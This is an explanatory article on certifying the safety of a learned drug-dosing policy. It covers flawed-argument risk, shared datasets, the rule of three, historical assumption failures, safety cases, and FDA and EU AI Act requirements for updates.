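In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 when it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Suppose the dosing policy harms 2% of patients if the certificate is false and 5% if an assumption is false. The overall risk is then about 0.007, or seven times the certified rate, and false assumptions still account for about three-quarters of it.

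Ord and colleagues argue that if the argument for an extremely low probability is flawed, the true risk is probably higher than stated, because almost any other value is higher. This reasoning works for a certified rate of 0.001 but not for one of 0.3, which the true rate could easily fall below. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It concludes that the upper limit on that risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

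The 10% in the calculation is a judgement, since no dataset contains it. Ord and colleagues suggest breaking such a judgement into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. For a dosing policy, an expert might put these at 0.99, 0.93 and 0.98, which multiply to about 0.90 and leave about a 10% chance that at least one of the three fails.

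Evidence about mistakes in published work can keep such guesses from being too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. An example from the safe learning literature is Thomas's correction to *High Confidence Policy Improvement*.

### One dataset behind every copy

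Suppose 1,000 infusion pumps run the same policy and together treat 5,000 patients a day. The rate ε applies to each patient separately, so the daily number of violations stays fairly close to its average. But δ applies to the dataset, which all the pumps share, so there is up to a 5% chance that every pump exceeds the certified rate, and otherwise none does.

If each pump instead had its own policy, trained and tested on its own data, up to about 50 of the 1,000 would exceed the rate. The average number of bad pumps is the same in both cases, but with a shared policy an operator cannot count on good pumps to make up for bad ones. Separate datasets protect only against bad luck in the data. If all the developers used the same faulty cost function, all the policies could still be unsafe.

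A shared fault is at least easier to notice, because the operator can pool results from all the pumps. If the true violation rate were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the pumps would cause about 100 violations on the first day instead of five. Releasing the policy to ten pumps first would limit the damage. Those ten would cause about seven violations a week at the higher rate and about one every 20 days at the lower rate.

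### Why most accepted policies can be unsafe

A certificate with δ = 0.05 means that an unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that an accepted policy is safe also depends on how many of the tested policies are unsafe, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Suppose 1,000 companies each submit one policy, tested on the company's own data. Ten of the policies are safe, and each of these has a 0.8 chance of passing. The 990 unsafe policies each have a 0.05 chance of passing.

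| | Submitted | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies | 10 | 8 |
| Unsafe policies | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57.5 |

About 86% of the accepted policies are unsafe (49.5 of 57.5), even though the guarantee held for every test. If half of the submitted policies were safe, the figure would be about 6%.

The 86% is a worst case in one respect, because only a policy just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing a well-calibrated test. A far more dangerous policy usually has a much smaller chance, so many of the unsafe policies that pass may exceed the limit only slightly.

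A buyer cannot see how many submitted policies are safe, but can learn something from how many pass. Here 5.75% pass, barely more than the 5% that could pass if every policy were unsafe. As with certified training sets, dividing δ by the share that pass gives an upper bound on the share of passing policies that are unsafe, here 87%. A buyer who sees only the passing policies cannot calculate this, so a regulator would need companies to report failed tests too.

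*Certified Safety Curation* reports the same effect for training sets. On some tasks, every certificate was false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reading the certification rate alongside the certificate.

A smaller δ lowers the share of accepted policies that are unsafe. If δ were 0.001 and safe policies still had a 0.8 chance of passing, one unsafe policy would pass for every eight safe ones, making that share about 11%. Keeping the 0.8 chance would take roughly two and a half times as many test runs.

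### Exposure and the rule of three

A small violation rate can still mean many injuries. At ε = 0.001 and 5,000 runs a day, the operator should expect five violations a day, or about 1,800 a year. For the operator to expect no more than one a year, the rate would have to be about one in 1.8 million.

Suppose an operator observes *n* runs without a violation. If the true rate is ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)^*n*, or approximately *e*^(−*n*ε). It falls to 5% when *n*ε is about 3, which gives the rule of three: with 95% confidence, the rate is at most about

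$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A supervised trial of 300 patients without harm therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate. At full release, a 1% rate would still mean 50 violations a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without harm, and lowering it to one violation a year takes three years of full operation without a violation. If the operator observes one violation, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, and with two, about 6.3/*n*.

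An operator can also use the rule to decide how fast to expand. After *n* harmless runs, the expected number of violations in the next *n*/3 runs is at most about one, at the same confidence. The operator could follow a harmless trial of 300 patients with 100 more, then 133, and so on, reaching batches of 5,000 after about 14 steps if no violation occurs. A policy that harms one patient in 1,000 would almost certainly cause a violation before then.

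The operator has to fix the number of runs in advance and must not restart the count after each violation. If the true violation rate is 0.002, a given series of 3,000 runs has only a 0.25% chance of containing no violations. But at 5,000 runs a day, an operator who restarted after every violation would get such a series after about 40 days on average, and by then about 400 patients would have been harmed.

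The calculation uses the policy's own results, so it needs no model of the patient and no weights. It assumes that the runs are independent, conditions stay the same and staff notice every violation.

### Assumptions that have failed in practice

A cost function can contain an error, for example by reading blood pressure in the wrong unit. Ord and colleagues recount a similar error in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of control software used imperial units and the software that received its output expected metric ones. If the cost function is wrong, every later calculation can be correct but apply to the wrong quantity. Held-out data would not reveal the error, because the same function would label them.

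Errors in the records can have a similar effect. Ord and colleagues estimate from several hospital studies that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. If a tenth of those errors leave a wrong dose in the record, 0.1–0.2% of recorded doses are wrong. That is at least as high as the 0.1% rate of harm allowed for a policy with ε = 0.001.

**Changed conditions.** An Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 after code left over from the earlier Ariane 4 set off a series of failures. Ariane 4's flight path never produced readings too large for the code. Ariane 5 flew a different path, so years of successful Ariane 4 flights were poor evidence that the code was safe for Ariane 5. Zubia and colleagues consider some difference between the training and real environments inevitable in most practical applications.

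**Hidden causes in the records.** For years, observational studies suggested that women who took hormone therapy after menopause had less heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormone therapy or a placebo, found slightly more heart disease in the treated group. The results differed partly because the women who chose the therapy in the earlier studies tended to be healthier and better off already. An offline learner trained on the earlier records could have learned to recommend the therapy to protect the heart, and a test on more of those records would have supported the recommendation.

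**Rare events missing from the records.** Ord and colleagues describe a widely used search routine in Java's standard libraries that had a bug nobody found for nine years. The bug appears only when the routine searches very large lists, and earlier use had not included enough of them. Recorded runs can miss rare events in the same way. An event that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 95% chance of being absent from a record of 500 runs.

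**People adapting to the agent.** In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and not properly monitoring the road. People often supervise a system less closely when it seems reliable. A hospital's recorded data come from a time when nurses chose the doses themselves and watched the results. If nurses check patients less often once a pump chooses the doses, the same wrong dose can do more harm than it did when the data were recorded.

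Some of these failures could also affect a supervised trial. Randomly assigning treatment would avoid hidden confounding, but the trial would use the same cost function, and nurses might be more attentive during it than in the year after.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of offshore oil platforms in the UK, for example, have to write one. For a learned policy, the statistical certificate would support one step of the argument, and other evidence would have to support the certificate's assumptions.

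| Claim | Possible evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost function measures the harm that matters | Doctors review a random sample of runs, including runs with a cost of zero | Patients who came to harm in runs with no recorded cost |
| The policy meets its limit under recorded conditions | A safety test on held-out data, with a second team checking the code | Undisclosed earlier tests on the same data |
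| Current conditions resemble the recorded ones | The policy makes recommendations from live readings that nobody follows | Readings or patients unlike any in the record |
| No hidden cause distorts the estimated effects | A supervised trial with randomly assigned treatment | Different results in the trial and the records |
| Errors do limited damage | A fixed cap on the dose, an alarm, and a return to the doctors' usual treatment | Harm that occurs below the cap or before the alarm |

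Separate lines of evidence are valuable because they are unlikely to fail together. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces the remaining risk if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

However, independence is hard to achieve. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and both rely on the same cost function, which has a 4% chance of being wrong. If the remaining risk in each argument comes from separate causes, the chance that both are flawed is about 4.4%. A second statistical test on the same records would add little, while a dose cap based on pharmacology would still work if the records were misleading.

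The safety case must also include a rule for when to stop using the policy. At the certified rate of 0.001, the hospital network would expect five violations a day and see 15 or more on only about one day in 4,400. If the true rate rose to 0.004, the network would see at least 15 on about 90% of days. A rule to return to the doctors' treatment after 15 violations in a day would rarely stop a policy that meets its limit, and would usually catch a fourfold rise within a day. The rule works only if harm becomes visible quickly. For damage that appears months later, the network would need an earlier warning sign, such as abnormal readings.

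### What regulators ask for

A learning system is a problem for regulators because the version they approve may differ from the one patients receive a year later. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

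The preceding edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers changes made by people or automatically by software, and suggests setting boundaries for automatic updates. The manufacturer should define in advance the criteria that a change must meet. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.

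These recommendations resemble the safety tests described earlier, with acceptance criteria in place of the budget and δ. A plan would still need to limit the total chance of error, which grows with each update. A reviewer would need the expected frequency of updates to calculate that total, and FDA recommends that plans state it. A manufacturer could divide a fixed total chance of error among the updates, as Tangri and Calliess do in Dejavu.

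The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can face legal action. One example of a departure in FDA's 2024 edition is failing to meet a pre-specified performance criterion. Significant changes outside the plan probably need a new application. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use the plan to turn a blood-pressure controller into a general treatment planner.

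The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. According to *Recital 128*, changes a system learns in use do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them.

The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose, according to the 2024 text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*. A limit on ε with a stated δ fits this description well, but the provision does not set a number. Providers must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For that they need to estimate the overall risk, which ε alone would understate because it leaves out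 the chance that an assumption is false.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and the second includes medical devices. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to carry out assessments.

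A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using a dosing system released before August 2028 without the Act's high-risk duties applying to it, as long as the design did not change significantly. Medical device law would still apply.

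The regulation moves robots and other machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly, and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. According to the preamble, a system intended solely to optimise performance or improve efficiency does not perform a safety function. An agent sold only to save energy in a data centre might therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, even though it must keep the servers within a safe temperature range.
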